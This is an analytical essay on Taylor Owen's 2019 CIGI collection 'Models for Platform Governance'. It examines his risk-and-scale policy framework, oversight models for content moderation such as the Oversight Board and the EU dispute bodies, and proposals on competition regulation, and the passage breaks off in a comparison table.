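# Taylor Owen's 2019 essay series Models for Platform Governance

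## The collection and Owen's framework

*Models for Platform Governance* is a collection of fifteen short essays, with an introduction, on how governments might regulate companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, released the series in late October 2019, online and as a booklet of about a hundred pages. Taylor Owen, a media scholar at McGill University in Montreal and a senior fellow at CIGI, edited the series. He had sat on CIGI's board until that year.

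The nineteen authors include legal and media scholars, campaigners, and four officials of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Their essays consider different approaches. Kate Klonick assesses the board that Facebook was then creating to review its decisions on users' posts, Gene Kimmelman wants changes to competition policy, and Victor Pickard would tax platforms to pay for journalism. Owen's introduction places these proposals in a framework. The OECD officials' essay and one by Damian Tambini of the London School of Economics bear most directly on whether that framework is sound.

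A platform here means a digital service that connects two or more groups of users, such as readers, sellers and advertisers, and sets the terms on which they deal with each other. *What is platform governance?* (Gorwa, 2019) uses "platform governance" for all the layers of relationships among companies, users, advertisers, governments and other political actors, so a company's own rules for its users also count as governance. Owen uses the term more narrowly, mainly for a public agenda that joins content, data and competition policy. Another contributor, Sean McDonald, has doubts about the term.

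### Why the series appeared in 2019

Owen traces the start of the "techlash", a turn of opinion against technology companies, to the 2016 US presidential election. During the campaign, Russian operatives posed as Americans on social media, and Russian military hackers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails. Owen says that Donald Trump won with Russian aid. US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia tried to help Trump, but they did not assess whether the effort changed the result.

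Two later events kept legislators' attention on the subject, though Owen's introduction mentions neither. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz that most of them had never taken. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Copies of the video spread faster than the platforms could delete them.

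The policies were older than the series. Owen notes that many of them come from a 2018 report he wrote with Ed Greenspon for the Public Policy Forum, an Ottawa think tank, and from a discussion paper he prepared for a government conference on culture and the internet. Canadian Heritage's *International Meeting on Diversity of Content in the Digital Age* records that conference, which took place in February 2019. The October series added an attempt to sort the policies into an international programme. CIGI intended the programme for the International Grand Committee, a self-selected group of parliamentarians from several countries that was to meet in Dublin in November.

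### Private spaces and public costs

Owen's introduction begins with the two decades in which governments considered digital technology broadly good for democracy and regulated it lightly. During that time, public discussion moved onto services that private companies own and run for profit. Owen writes that platforms are "more like shopping malls than town squares." The public may enter, but the owner decides how the place works.

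The owner also keeps the profits, while much of the damage falls on other people. Economists call such damage, like the smoke from a factory, a negative externality. Owen sorts it into social, economic and democratic harms. The social harms are a more toxic public debate, the spread of false information, polarization, and the mental health effects of products designed to be addictive. The economic harms come from monopoly. A few companies are large enough to keep rivals out, and they control data, advertising and the selection of what people see. The democratic harms are a shortage of reliable information for voters and threats to elections.

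The framework depends on Owen's next claim, that governments are badly organized to deal with these problems. Privacy, competition, hate speech, digital literacy, media policy and artificial intelligence (AI) usually belong to different departments, which follow different precedents and have no shared staff of experts. Owen thinks the confusion produces inertia, and that governments then tend to default to letting the companies regulate themselves.

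Owen documents few of the harms he asserts. Apart from his own earlier work, the introduction cites a magazine article and a book on monopoly by the legal scholar Tim Wu. Researchers still dispute how far social media cause polarization or poor mental health. But Owen's point about departments does not depend on the size of any single harm, and Tambini's essay argues for it better than Owen does. Tambini observes that if a site with a handful of subscribers deletes a post, hardly anyone would call it censorship, but if Facebook deletes the same post, the author may lose most of the audience. So a competition authority that lets a platform grow by merger also changes how the platform's content rules affect free speech, whether or not it considers speech. Tambini finds a similar gap in Britain's proposed digital services tax, which would take a percentage of advertising revenue but give companies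 no reason to behave better.

Owen claims three benefits for a platform governance approach. It connects social, economic and democratic harms that people usually discuss separately. It brings separate policy areas into one agenda. It also gives countries a common frame for learning from each other and acting together, so that their combined market is large enough for the companies to take them seriously. The third benefit is probably the most important for a country of Canada's size, since a global company can more easily ignore or threaten to leave one mid-sized market than several at once.

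Later research suggests that Owen's three headings fairly described governments' concerns. Flew and Su (2022) scanned 65 public inquiries and studied 20 of them closely, from seven countries, the European Union and the United Nations. They grouped the issues under competition, content and digital rights, which is close to Owen's list. They found that governments gave similar reasons for regulating but agreed much less on how to do it.

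Within weeks, Owen restated the agenda in *The Case for Platform Governance* (2019). He kept the three dimensions described below but gave the companies' products more credit, calling their spread empowering and a source of real social progress. He also looked further ahead, to biotechnology, AI, connected household devices and the merging of people with digital technology, and aimed both to limit social harms and to hold the new centres of power democratically accountable. Tworek and Owen (2023), in *Platform Governance in Canada*, added a fourth dimension, infrastructure, meaning the communications networks, computing, energy and human labour on which platforms run. They credited the revised scheme to work they had done in 2021 and 2022 with Nanjala Nyabola, another contributor to the 2019 collection. *Global Platform Governance* (2026), a book the three edited, keeps all four dimensions.

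### Fourteen policies by scale and risk

The 2019 framework has three dimensions. Policy coordination means a government should address content, data and competition together, because fixing one part of the problem may leave the rest unchanged. Scale is the level at which countries should act. Regulatory risk is Owen's rating (low, moderate or high) of how complex and hazardous a policy would be to implement.

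Owen divides policies into three groups by scale. Some are nationally led, such as rules on speech, where each country writes its own and learns from the others' experiments. Others need international coordination, in which countries pass separate but aligned laws. Owen's example is ad targeting. If one country restricts it, a company can treat that country as an exception, but if many do so on similar terms, the company has a reason to change its product. The third group needs international collaboration on a shared rule that applies and is enforced in the same way everywhere. Owen's example is AI standards, which pose a collective action problem because each country might gain from a common standard and still be tempted to go easy on its own firms.

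Owen's table places fourteen policies on these two scales. Rearranged as a grid, it looks like this:

| Scale | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally led | Civic journalism; digital literacy | Restrictions on mergers and acquisitions | Content moderation |
| International coordination | Ad transparency; research | Bot and agent identification; modernized antitrust | Liability; data rights |
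| International collaboration | Fair taxation | Misinformation-focused cyber security; data portability and interoperability | Algorithmic accountability |

Content moderation covers decisions to remove, demote, label or leave up what users post. Liability, short for intermediary liability, concerns when a company is legally responsible for those posts. Data portability lets users take their data to another service, and interoperability lets users of one service communicate or exchange data with users of another. Algorithmic accountability would hold companies responsible for what their automated systems do.

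Five policies are rated low risk, five moderate and four high. Four are nationally led, six call for coordination and four for collaboration. The grid shows that the two ratings are largely unrelated, which is hard to see in Owen's list. The six coordination policies split evenly, two at each level of risk. Every scale has at least one policy at every level, so a reform that one country can carry out alone is not necessarily low risk.

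Owen doesn't explain how he arrived at the ratings. He calls the table a typology that is "not intended to be definitive" and leaves several rows undefined. The "Research" row is only that word, and he never discusses bots or cyber security in the text around the table. His idea of risk also combines properties that don't always occur together. He says low-risk policies have a high degree of consensus and are safe to implement, while high-risk ones are complex and need real invention. But a tax on digital sales may be simple to design and very hard for governments to agree on. Owen rates fair taxation as low risk, even though he assigns it to the most demanding level of international action.

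His text and table are also inconsistent. In the text, he lists reforms that he says have wide consensus and limited risk, and blames a lack of political will for governments' failure to adopt more of them. The list includes stronger privacy law, with more rights for individuals and more power for regulators, but in the table he rates data rights as high risk. It also includes competition policy that would restrict and even reverse acquisitions, and stop a company from both owning a platform and developing the products that run on it. In the table, he rates merger restrictions and modernized antitrust as moderate risk.

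Perhaps Owen meant something broader by "data rights" than an updated privacy statute, but he does not say so, and the difference matters in practice. A minister who started with the low-risk rows would fund journalism, literacy and research, open up political advertising and tax the companies, but would leave the collection of personal data and the size of the companies much as they were. Following Owen's prose instead would mean taking on both at once.

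### Who should make the rules on speech

Owen admits a tension in the scale dimension. He thinks no single state can change how the platform economy works, so governance must be global. But he also accepts subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made at the most local level able to make them well, and applies it to speech.

Tambini argues that any new definition of harmful speech will be controversial, because whether words are insulting, threatening or an incitement to violence depends on context and culture. Citizens should therefore be able to see who wrote the definition and contest it. He also helps explain Owen's "high" rating for content moderation, which Owen does not explain himself, by pointing to the danger of censorship. Critics of the British government's *Online Harms White Paper*, a 2019 plan for regulating social media, said that it would let officials and companies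 decide the limits of speech between themselves. The European Court of Human Rights requires such limits to be set out in law, where parliament and the public can examine them.

European countries in 2019 were also making their own platform rules without waiting for one another. They were adding to European Union rules from the early days of the commercial web, under which a platform was not liable for illegal material until someone notified the company of it. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 threatened fines for platforms that failed to remove illegal hate speech. A French law of December 2018 dealt with deliberate disinformation during election campaigns. Britain was planning to give platforms a "duty of care" towards users. The European Commission relied mostly on voluntary codes for content, while it fined Google more than eight billion euros in competition cases.

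Tambini sees fragmentation between tax, competition and content regulators inside each country, and between countries inside a single market. Owen's call for coordination within and between governments addresses both. But Tambini does not expect subsidiarity to prevail completely. Companies want one set of rules, and he predicts that efficiency will force a Europe-wide minimum standard for acceptable speech, with further standards that individual platforms choose for themselves. He calls the division of work between European and national regulators the key question, but leaves it open. He also warns that strict rules for the big platforms may push harmful material to parts of the internet that are harder for regulators to reach, a limit that applies to every row of Owen's table.

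Two political scientists doubt that global rules and local control can be combined, at least for speech. Haggart (2019) presented *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem* in Berlin a month after the CIGI series came out. He adapts the economist Dani Rodrik's argument that a country cannot fully combine deep economic globalization, democracy and national self-determination. In Haggart's version the three are global platform governance, democracy and national sovereignty, and any two rule out the third. If the same speech rules apply everywhere and countries remain sovereign, voters in each country cannot change the rules, because the rules would then differ between countries. Haggart proposes giving up uniformity and aiming for national systems that answer to their own voters and can work alongside one another.

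Owen's table avoids part of this trilemma by assigning issues to different levels, so that a country could keep its own speech law and still share a technical standard. Part of the trilemma remains because the issues overlap. Owen makes content moderation a national matter and liability a matter for international coordination, but liability law is one of the strongest tools a state has for influencing moderation. A company that risks a fine for leaving a post up will take more posts down, so countries that align their liability rules are already agreeing on a good deal about speech.

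In a later chapter, *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham*, Drezner explains why governments may not manage to agree on a common standard. He begins with a coordination game in which a couple would rather holiday together than apart, though one prefers the beach and the other the mountains. Governments are often in the same position. All of them gain from agreement, but each wants the version closest to its existing law, and those with the largest markets have the most leverage because companies follow their biggest customers. Sometimes, though, the burden of changing outweighs the benefit of agreeing. Drezner gives the example of electrical sockets. Travellers would love a single design, but no country will rewire itself to provide one.

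Drezner puts online content in the same class as the sockets. The US constitution protects speech that many democracies ban, while China forbids "smearing national heroes and martyrs". Since no agreement would suit all the great powers, Drezner expects a few token agreements without enforcement, with real regulation at the national level. This supports Owen's position on content moderation but strongly undermines his position on liability. Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what users post, has no equivalent elsewhere. Drezner's argument is much weaker against Owen's other international policies because it depends on adjustment costs, which would have to be worked out separately for taxes, portability and advertising.

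### Whether platforms are one kind of thing

Perset, West, Winickoff and Wyckoff, the OECD officials, raise the more basic objection that platforms are older than the internet. Newspapers, stock markets and credit card companies also bring separate groups of customers together. Online platforms differ in their economics. A service becomes more useful as more people join it, it can reach the whole world with few staff or buildings, it uses its users' data to improve, and its users find it hard to leave. In some markets, one company takes nearly all the business.

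But when the OECD profiled twelve successful platform companies, it found that they varied too widely in size, function, income and profitability to fit into a few categories, let alone one industry. Some earn their money from advertising, others from transaction fees or subscriptions. The officials conclude that no single "platform regulation" could suit them all. They add that the Western debate was overlooking Chinese companies, and name Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, whose WeChat payment service already worked in 49 countries outside China. They were right to draw attention to Chinese companies, but they left out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which soon became the one that mattered most to Western users.

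Owen lists fourteen policies rather than proposing one omnibus law, and different policies would apply to different companies. But all the companies he names are American, and he does not distinguish between the companies within a row of his table. A liability rule that makes sense for a video site may not suit a marketplace or a private messaging service, and a legislator could not learn this from the table.

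The OECD officials propose acting earlier instead. They start from the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Ordinary regulation comes at that late stage, when a finished product has to be fitted into existing law. "Upstream" governance would instead shape the process of innovation by trying to anticipate problems, including many different groups in the discussion, and steering development towards agreed public goals. Its tools include regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, small policy experiments that a government can quickly expand or drop, industry codes, audits and certification.

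Their test case is AI, where countries agreed on principles quickly by the standards of international diplomacy. Japan proposed guidelines for AI research at a meeting of G7 ministers in 2016. In May 2018 an OECD committee set up a group of more than fifty experts from government, business and elsewhere to explore principles. Forty countries adhered to the resulting OECD AI Principles in May 2019, and in June the G20 adopted principles that drew on them, which brought in large economies outside the OECD.

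The essay is thin evidence for a new way of governing platforms. The officials are describing their own organization's work, and the success they report is that governments signed the principles. The principles are general and not legally binding, and five months after their adoption nobody could have known whether they had changed what any company built. Facebook was also fifteen years old in 2019 and had more than two billion users, so according to the Collingridge dilemma, the easy time to change it had long passed. Upstream governance is more useful for a platform's next product than for its existing business.

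The OECD principles also fit poorly into Owen's category of international collaboration, in which countries apply and enforce one rule uniformly. Owen uses AI standards as his example of collaboration, but the OECD text lets each government decide how to carry it out, which by his definitions is at most coordination.

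## Proposals for overseeing online speech

Owen rates content moderation as high risk, and Susan Etlinger, an analyst of AI and digital strategy, helps explain why. In 2016 Facebook removed "Napalm Girl", Nick Ut's photograph of a naked nine-year-old, Kim Phúc, fleeing a napalm attack in the Vietnam War. Norway's largest newspaper accused the company of censorship. Facebook replied that it was difficult to allow a photograph of a naked child in one case but not in others, but later restored the picture.

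Etlinger argues that the decision was more than one editor's mistake. Moderation software handles context badly, so it flags innocent posts and misses violent ones, and the companies hire people to check the doubtful cases. The software also learns from their decisions, so an exception for one photograph can change how it treats others. The volume is also enormous, with people sending 500 million tweets and watching more than a billion hours of YouTube video every day in 2019.

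Small languages add to the difficulty. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer whom Etlinger interviewed, said that judging in real time whether a remark may lead to harm takes a team of local interpreters who know the dialect. The companies also face financial pressure, because their share prices rise and fall with the number of users and the time those users spend on the platforms, and managers answer to shareholders as well as to the public.

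Etlinger was describing the software of 2019. Meta, which changed its name from Facebook in 2021, says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has begun using more advanced AI to enforce its rules. Better software may make fewer mistakes, but someone still has to decide whether a rule against child nudity should have an exception for a war photograph.

The collection offers three models for overseeing platforms' moderation decisions. A social media council would bring together platforms, civil society groups and others to advise on or review moderation. Facebook's Oversight Board reviews only that company's decisions. Informal codes are promises that companies work out with governments or campaigners. The European Union has since created dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms.

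| Model | Who sets the rules | Who decides | What binds the company | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media council | Human rights law, perhaps through a code | A council of platforms, civil society and others | Its own promise, or a law if the state adds one | Undecided; industry bodies usually charge members |
| Oversight Board | Mostly the company | 11 to 40 board members | A charter, for rulings on single posts only | The company, through a trust |
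| Informal codes | Companies, with governments or campaigners | Each company | Public pressure and the threat of a law | Each company bears its own costs |
| EU dispute bodies | Mostly the company, within the law | A certified body that the user picks | A duty to engage in good faith | Usually the platform |

### Social media councils

Heidi Tworek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, wants a permanent forum where people can regularly raise questions such as whether platform companies enforce their rules evenly or pay more attention to large markets whose governments might legislate. Her essay opens with a May 2019 hearing of the International Grand Committee, where Facebook's representatives said the company removes pages that impersonate politicians. Andy Daniel, the Speaker of St Lucia's House of Assembly, found this intriguing because his prime minister had been trying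 for some time to have such a page removed and Facebook had not replied.

Pierre François Docquir describes the version of a social media council that ARTICLE 19, a free speech organization, had been promoting. Companies would join voluntarily and promise to carry out the council's decisions in good faith. The council would judge their conduct by international human rights law. Docquir prefers this to a company's own terms of service, which give users almost no remedy, and to laws like Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which make companies apply criminal law under short deadlines.

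ARTICLE 19 had not settled how its proposed social media council would work. The council could apply human rights law directly, or it could first write a code that adapts the law to moderation and gives its members stricter guidance. Either way, companies would keep some freedom to set their own standards, though Docquir would allow a dominant company less. The council could only advise on companies' rules, or it could review individual decisions. To review decisions, it would need procedures for evidence, time limits and confidentiality, and it would have to accept complaints from anyone.

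Docquir thinks national and international councils could be combined. National councils would understand the local language and politics, which fits the principle of subsidiarity that Tambini applies to speech. An international council would keep a common code and help to resolve disagreements. The weak point is that companies only promise to comply, so one that loses an important case can leave. To keep companies from leaving, Docquir relies on their wish to regain users' trust and avoid a harsher law.

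Tworek is less committed to a voluntary scheme. She borrows four types of regulation from the Australian Law Reform Commission:

- **Self-regulation:** an industry writes and enforces its own rules.
- **Quasi-regulation:** a government pushes the industry to do so but neither writes nor enforces the rules.
- **Co-regulation:** the industry writes and runs the rules under a law that lets the state enforce them.
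- **Statutory regulation:** the government makes the rules and puts them into effect.

Tworek's list of possible functions for the councils includes hearing from people who have suffered abuse online, documenting appeals, giving researchers access to data, discussing moderators' working conditions and establishing fines. A voluntary forum could do most of this, but it could not impose fines without a law. A country that chooses among these functions is therefore also choosing a type of regulation, and Tworek leaves that choice to each country. She offers councils as an interim measure and accepts that they would not change the platforms' business models.

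### Facebook's Oversight Board

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St John's University in New York, argues for Facebook's Oversight Board in the collection. Facebook published the Board's charter in September 2019 after consulting about 2,000 people outside the company. Users can appeal to the Board when Facebook removes a post, and Facebook must obey the ruling on that post. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Facebook may refuse if it publicly explains why.

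Making the Board's views on policy non-binding was a compromise. Many of the people consulted wanted these to bind Facebook too. Others replied that giving a board so much power would be no better than leaving it with Facebook, and that engineers might be unable to implement its rulings. Klonick thinks that having to give reasons still puts pressure on the company, because users can protest or leave. She also points to protections for the Board's independence. Facebook pays an initial endowment into a trust and cannot take it back, the Board chooses its own cases except when Facebook asks for an urgent review, and nobody can remove a member because of how they voted.

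Robert Gorwa, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, sees a more familiar practice, since mining and manufacturing companies have long submitted their policies to outside bodies. Firms often set up their own scheme after campaigners start one. Their motives include better publicity, a stronger bargaining position and avoiding costlier regulation, and Gorwa finds all of these plausible in Facebook's case. Tworek argues that forty people handling cases from the whole world will miss much of the context, and that a careful ruling may arrive too late for people like the Rohingya, whose violent expulsion from Myanmar was hastened by hateful posts on Facebook. She also questions whether a model built around one company can work.

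Klonick could accept everything Gorwa says about motives, since a company may set up a board for selfish reasons and still have to obey it. She proposes a reasonable test: the Board will start to earn legitimacy when users see Facebook carry out decisions that help users but go against the company's immediate interests. Tworek's objection about capacity is harder to answer, because nothing in the charter gives forty people the time or knowledge to judge disputes from every country.

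The record so far supports both women to some extent. According to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives an earlier total of 317 and says that 74% were implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already does. That percentage is generous because it includes work in progress, which may never be finished, and recommendations that Meta says it already follows, which led to no change.

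Some of the changes are real, though. Meta began labeling content that AI had created or altered. It also gave users more specific notices when it removed their posts after a government complaint. Turner reports that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. The notices come closer than the labels to passing Klonick's test, because governments may not welcome the notices.

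The Oversight Board appears to decide dozens of cases a year rather than thousands. The numbering in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* had reached at least 21 for 2026 by June, though it is not an exact count of rulings. The small caseload would matter less if every ruling changed the rule for all users, but the Board can only advise on policy.

The Oversight Board also took years to review one of Meta's harshest penalties, disabling accounts. It began work in 2020 and accepted its first review of the practice in the second half of 2025. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the Board found "serious questions" of due process. In October 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of an Instagram account for "No Kings", a protest movement against President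 Trump. Combs's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals. The Board has an expedited procedure for urgent cases, but even a quick ruling cannot restore the days a campaign lost before a vote.

Klonick's argument about money also needs qualifying. Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, says in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta has promised enough to secure the Board's operations through 2028. Meta cannot take back what it has paid into the trust, but it can decide not to pay again, and the Board's members know when the money is due to run out.

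### Informal codes

Gorwa disputes the claim, common among legislators in 2019, that platforms were unregulated, partly because European governments had been influencing the companies through voluntary agreements for more than a decade. In 2008 the EU brought 17 social networks together with regulators and child safety groups to write principles for protecting children. In 2010 five governments sponsored Clean IT, a project against terrorist content, which considered making every platform require real names. Civil society groups objected and the project ended, but Gorwa thinks it prepared the way for later pressure on companies to remove more material under their own terms of service.

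That pressure led to a code of conduct on hate speech in 2016. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter signed it and changed their terms of service worldwide, so a deal with European officials also changed the rules for users who had no vote in Europe. The process marginalized civil society groups from the start, and Tworek notes that some walked out in frustration. In January 2025 the European Commission brought a revised code into the DSA framework, though signing is still voluntary.

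Human rights groups had their own code, run through the Global Network Initiative, which began in 2008 after pressure over technology companies' conduct in China. Facebook, Google and Microsoft eventually joined. Members accept principles based on human rights law, assess their effects on human rights and submit to independent audits. Gorwa credits the initiative with encouraging companies to publish transparency reports, which became standard practice to some extent. But members sign non-disclosure agreements, and the public learns little about what the audits find.

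The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism is even more secretive. Its members share a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. When one company removes a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash so that the others can search for matching copies on their own services. This is fast, but in 2019 outsiders did not know how the forum defined terrorism or whether one company could challenge another's entry. A company that mistook a news report for propaganda could therefore lead others to repeat the error.

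Gorwa's examples show that companies change their behaviour under a credible threat of legislation. He wants future agreements to be more open and to include the people they affect, which would probably make them slower to negotiate.

### Europe's dispute bodies

Docquir's council depended on companies agreeing to join. According to Carozza, other companies "have not yet embraced" the scrutiny that Meta accepts. If that is right, the major platforms have not jointly accepted a voluntary council that judges their decisions, although advisory councils may still exist. The EU's dispute bodies are the nearest legal equivalent, and platforms cannot opt out of them.

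National regulators certify the dispute settlement bodies for up to five years and check that they are expert and independent of the platforms. Users normally pay little or nothing, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed nine bodies in April 2026, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026) announced another in June.

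The bodies differ from Docquir's council in the rules they apply. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, checks whether a platform followed its own policies, with some reference to human rights. The EU has given users a right to an outside appeal, but companies still write most of the rules, and their policies matter far more than national law in everyday moderation. The Commission says that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge*.

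Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes received and over 10,200 decisions made from April 2025 to March 2026. In 72% of those decisions the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. It reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Because people appeal against decisions they think are wrong, this figure does not measure the platforms' general error rate. The problem of missing content was worst for account suspensions, where the centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes but received the content it needed in fewer than 150.

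A user who wins a dispute may also get nothing. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, measured how often platforms ended up handling content as it had recommended. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports a rate close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. They work for User Rights and for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in a larger role for such bodies. The two platforms' cases may also have differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much depends on a company's willingness to cooperate.

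Oddly, Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts under a charter it wrote itself, while EU law requires it only to engage in good faith with bodies it does not control. A company may find it easier to accept binding rulings in a few dozen cases a year than in thousands.

The companies make most corrections themselves. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems over two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Hughes (2026), who runs the Appeals Centre and was the Oversight Board's founding director, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that decisions made outside the companies are still useful because they reveal patterns that regulators can act on. The argument is plausible, since the DSA requires very large platforms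 to reduce systemic risks and names compliance with these decisions as one way to do so. But this will help users only if regulators press platforms to comply.

### 8chan and the tech stack

The proposals for councils, boards and dispute bodies all assume that the company is willing to moderate. Joan Donovan, then a researcher at Harvard, writes about 8chan, an anonymous message board whose owner resisted moderation on principle. In August 2019, a gunman killed 22 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. A white supremacist manifesto, allegedly his, had appeared on 8chan hours earlier. The attack was the third mass shooting linked to the site in six months, after those in Christchurch and at a synagogue in Poway, California.

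Donovan asks which other companies could have acted, and sorts the candidates into seven levels of what engineers call the tech stack:

1. Individual websites, which set rules for their own users.
2. Platforms, search engines and apps, which affect what people can find.
3. Cloud services, which host websites.
4. Content delivery networks, which speed up websites and protect them from attacks.
5. Domain registrars, which register web addresses.
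6. Internet service providers, which connect people to the internet.
7. Governments, which can order blocks, and institutions such as libraries, which can block sites on their own networks.

Moderators at the second level could delete copies of the manifesto, but they had no power over 8chan. Two days after the shooting, Cloudflare, a content delivery network, stopped serving the site, which left it exposed to attacks that overwhelm a server with fake traffic. Tucows, the site's domain registrar, dropped it too. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company lacked the political legitimacy to decide which content was good or bad. Donovan agrees that society should not have to wait for such a company to decide what is unacceptable, but she saw no other way at the time to dismantle the site. 8chan returned in November 2019 as 8kun.

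Until there is a global strategy, Donovan wants companies to follow the country with the strictest law on hate speech, such as Germany. Chris Riley of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave Etlinger a good reason for caution when he said that a single set of norms would have to satisfy the lowest common denominator of every country, and that trying to impose one would promote cultural hegemony. German law would also be of limited help to a registrar, which can't delete one illegal post as a platform can and can only cut off the whole site, including its lawful content. Neither the Oversight Board nor the EU's dispute bodies would hear an appeal against this.

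### Countries the platforms cannot moderate

Nanjala Nyabola, a political analyst in Nairobi, focuses on places where the platforms operate but moderate badly. After Kenya's election in December 2007, hate speech spread by radio, text message and social media fuelled violence in which at least 1,500 people died. For the next election, in 2013, Cambridge Analytica surveyed more than 47,000 Kenyans and advised the Jubilee presidential campaign to concentrate on reaching young voters through social media. Nyabola objects to foreign companies profiting from elections whose consequences they will not have to live with. She also fears that targeted advertising leaves voters without a shared set of claims to debate.

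Kenya is weak evidence that platforms cause violence, because social media were only one channel in 2007, and Nyabola does not show how many votes the later campaigns changed. Myanmar is much stronger evidence, because in 2018 United Nations investigators identified Facebook as a channel for calls for genocide against the Rohingya, and the company acknowledged a connection. The government was a main party to the genocide, so nobody could expect a Myanmar regulator to protect the victims. Owen prefers national control over speech rules, which does not adequately address this problem.

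Nyabola proposes that a platform should not operate in a country until it can fully moderate all the major languages there. She concedes that this is expensive but replies that "the alternative is Myanmar." Piovesan, in Etlinger's essay, warns that if companies serve only the places where they have enough competent interpreters, the gap between people with and without access to social media will grow. Nyabola also credits the internet with helping to preserve smaller languages, whose speakers might be among the first to lose a service.

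Nyabola does not settle who would enforce the rule. She presents it as self-regulation, which would let each company judge whether it was ready. If governments enforced it instead, a repressive one could use gaps in moderation as an excuse to block a service its critics relied on. She also proposes an international body to set norms for political speech and work with national regulators, but it would face the same problem where the state itself spreads the hatred.

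The standard would be hard to meet even in rich countries. The Slovak association digiQ, which reports attacks on Roma, migrants and others, brought disputes to Appeals Centre Europe. The centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the digiQ cases it could review. Nearly all the disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak, an official EU language, that automated filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. digiQ chose which posts to submit, so the figure does not measure Slovak moderation as a whole. The centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

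## Proposals on data, competition and international institutions

Councils and dispute bodies can correct a platform's decisions, but users who keep losing disputes have no alternative if everyone they know stays on the platform. Six other essays in the collection propose changes to the conditions that give the companies this power. Gene Kimmelman would create a regulator to promote competition, Sean McDonald would give trustees control of data, and Robert Fay would set up an international board. Michel Girard adds technical standards to Fay's plan. Jonathon Penney adapts consumer protection to online information, and Victor Pickard would make the platforms help pay for journalism.

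### A regulator for digital competition

Kimmelman, a former chief counsel of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, begins by explaining why new companies rarely displace Google, Facebook or Amazon. He points to the features the OECD officials list, especially network effects, which draw people to a service that everyone else already uses. He adds that users' data make a platform's advertising more valuable. A newcomer needs a comparable number of users to compete, but can't attract them without already having them. Investors know this, so they tend to back start-ups that hope to sell themselves to the dominant company.

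Antitrust law can punish a company for abusing its position and can block some mergers. But a market like this would tend towards one dominant company even if that company never broke the law. Kimmelman therefore wants an expert regulator whose main task is to create competition. The regulator would also protect privacy, because the two aims can conflict. For example, a privacy rule that banned all data transfers between companies would stop rivals from connecting to a dominant network.

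Limits on collecting data would apply to every company. The stricter rules would apply only to platforms with "bottleneck power", a term Kimmelman takes from the Stigler Committee, a panel at the University of Chicago. A platform has this power when buyers or sellers mostly rely on it alone, so that other businesses cannot reach them elsewhere at a reasonable cost. Market share is a poor guide to this power, because a service with half the market may lack it if all its customers also use a competitor.

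Kimmelman would give the regulator three tools. The first is interoperability. The regulator could require Facebook to let Snapchat users communicate with their Facebook friends without joining Facebook. People could then choose a service for its quality and still reach everyone they know.

The second is a ban on platforms favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. If Amazon promoted Whole Foods, the grocery chain it owns, above other grocers on its marketplace, Kimmelman would probably call that discrimination. He is less sure about a phone that comes with its maker's app store, because the store may be part of the phone's operating system. The regulator would have to decide such cases quickly, because a rival may fail before a court rules.

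The third and most radical tool is merger review. The regulator would examine every purchase, however small, by a platform with bottleneck power, and the platform would have to show that the deal expanded competition. This would catch the purchase of a tiny company that might have become a rival. It would also stop many deals that make no difference to competition, and founders would lose some of their most likely buyers. Kimmelman thinks the prospect of a buyout already steers investment away from companies that might challenge the leaders, but he doesn't estimate how much investment would be lost without that prospect.

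The European Union and Britain have since passed laws with similar aims. The British law grew out of an expert panel's report to the government in March 2019, months before the CIGI series appeared.

| | Kimmelman's regulator | EU Digital Markets Act | UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with bottleneck power | Mostly those above set sizes | Those the regulator finds to have entrenched power |
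| Interoperability | Any dominant platform, on the regulator's order | Required for messaging and some device features | The regulator may require it |
| Favouring own products | Banned | Banned in rankings | The regulator may ban it |
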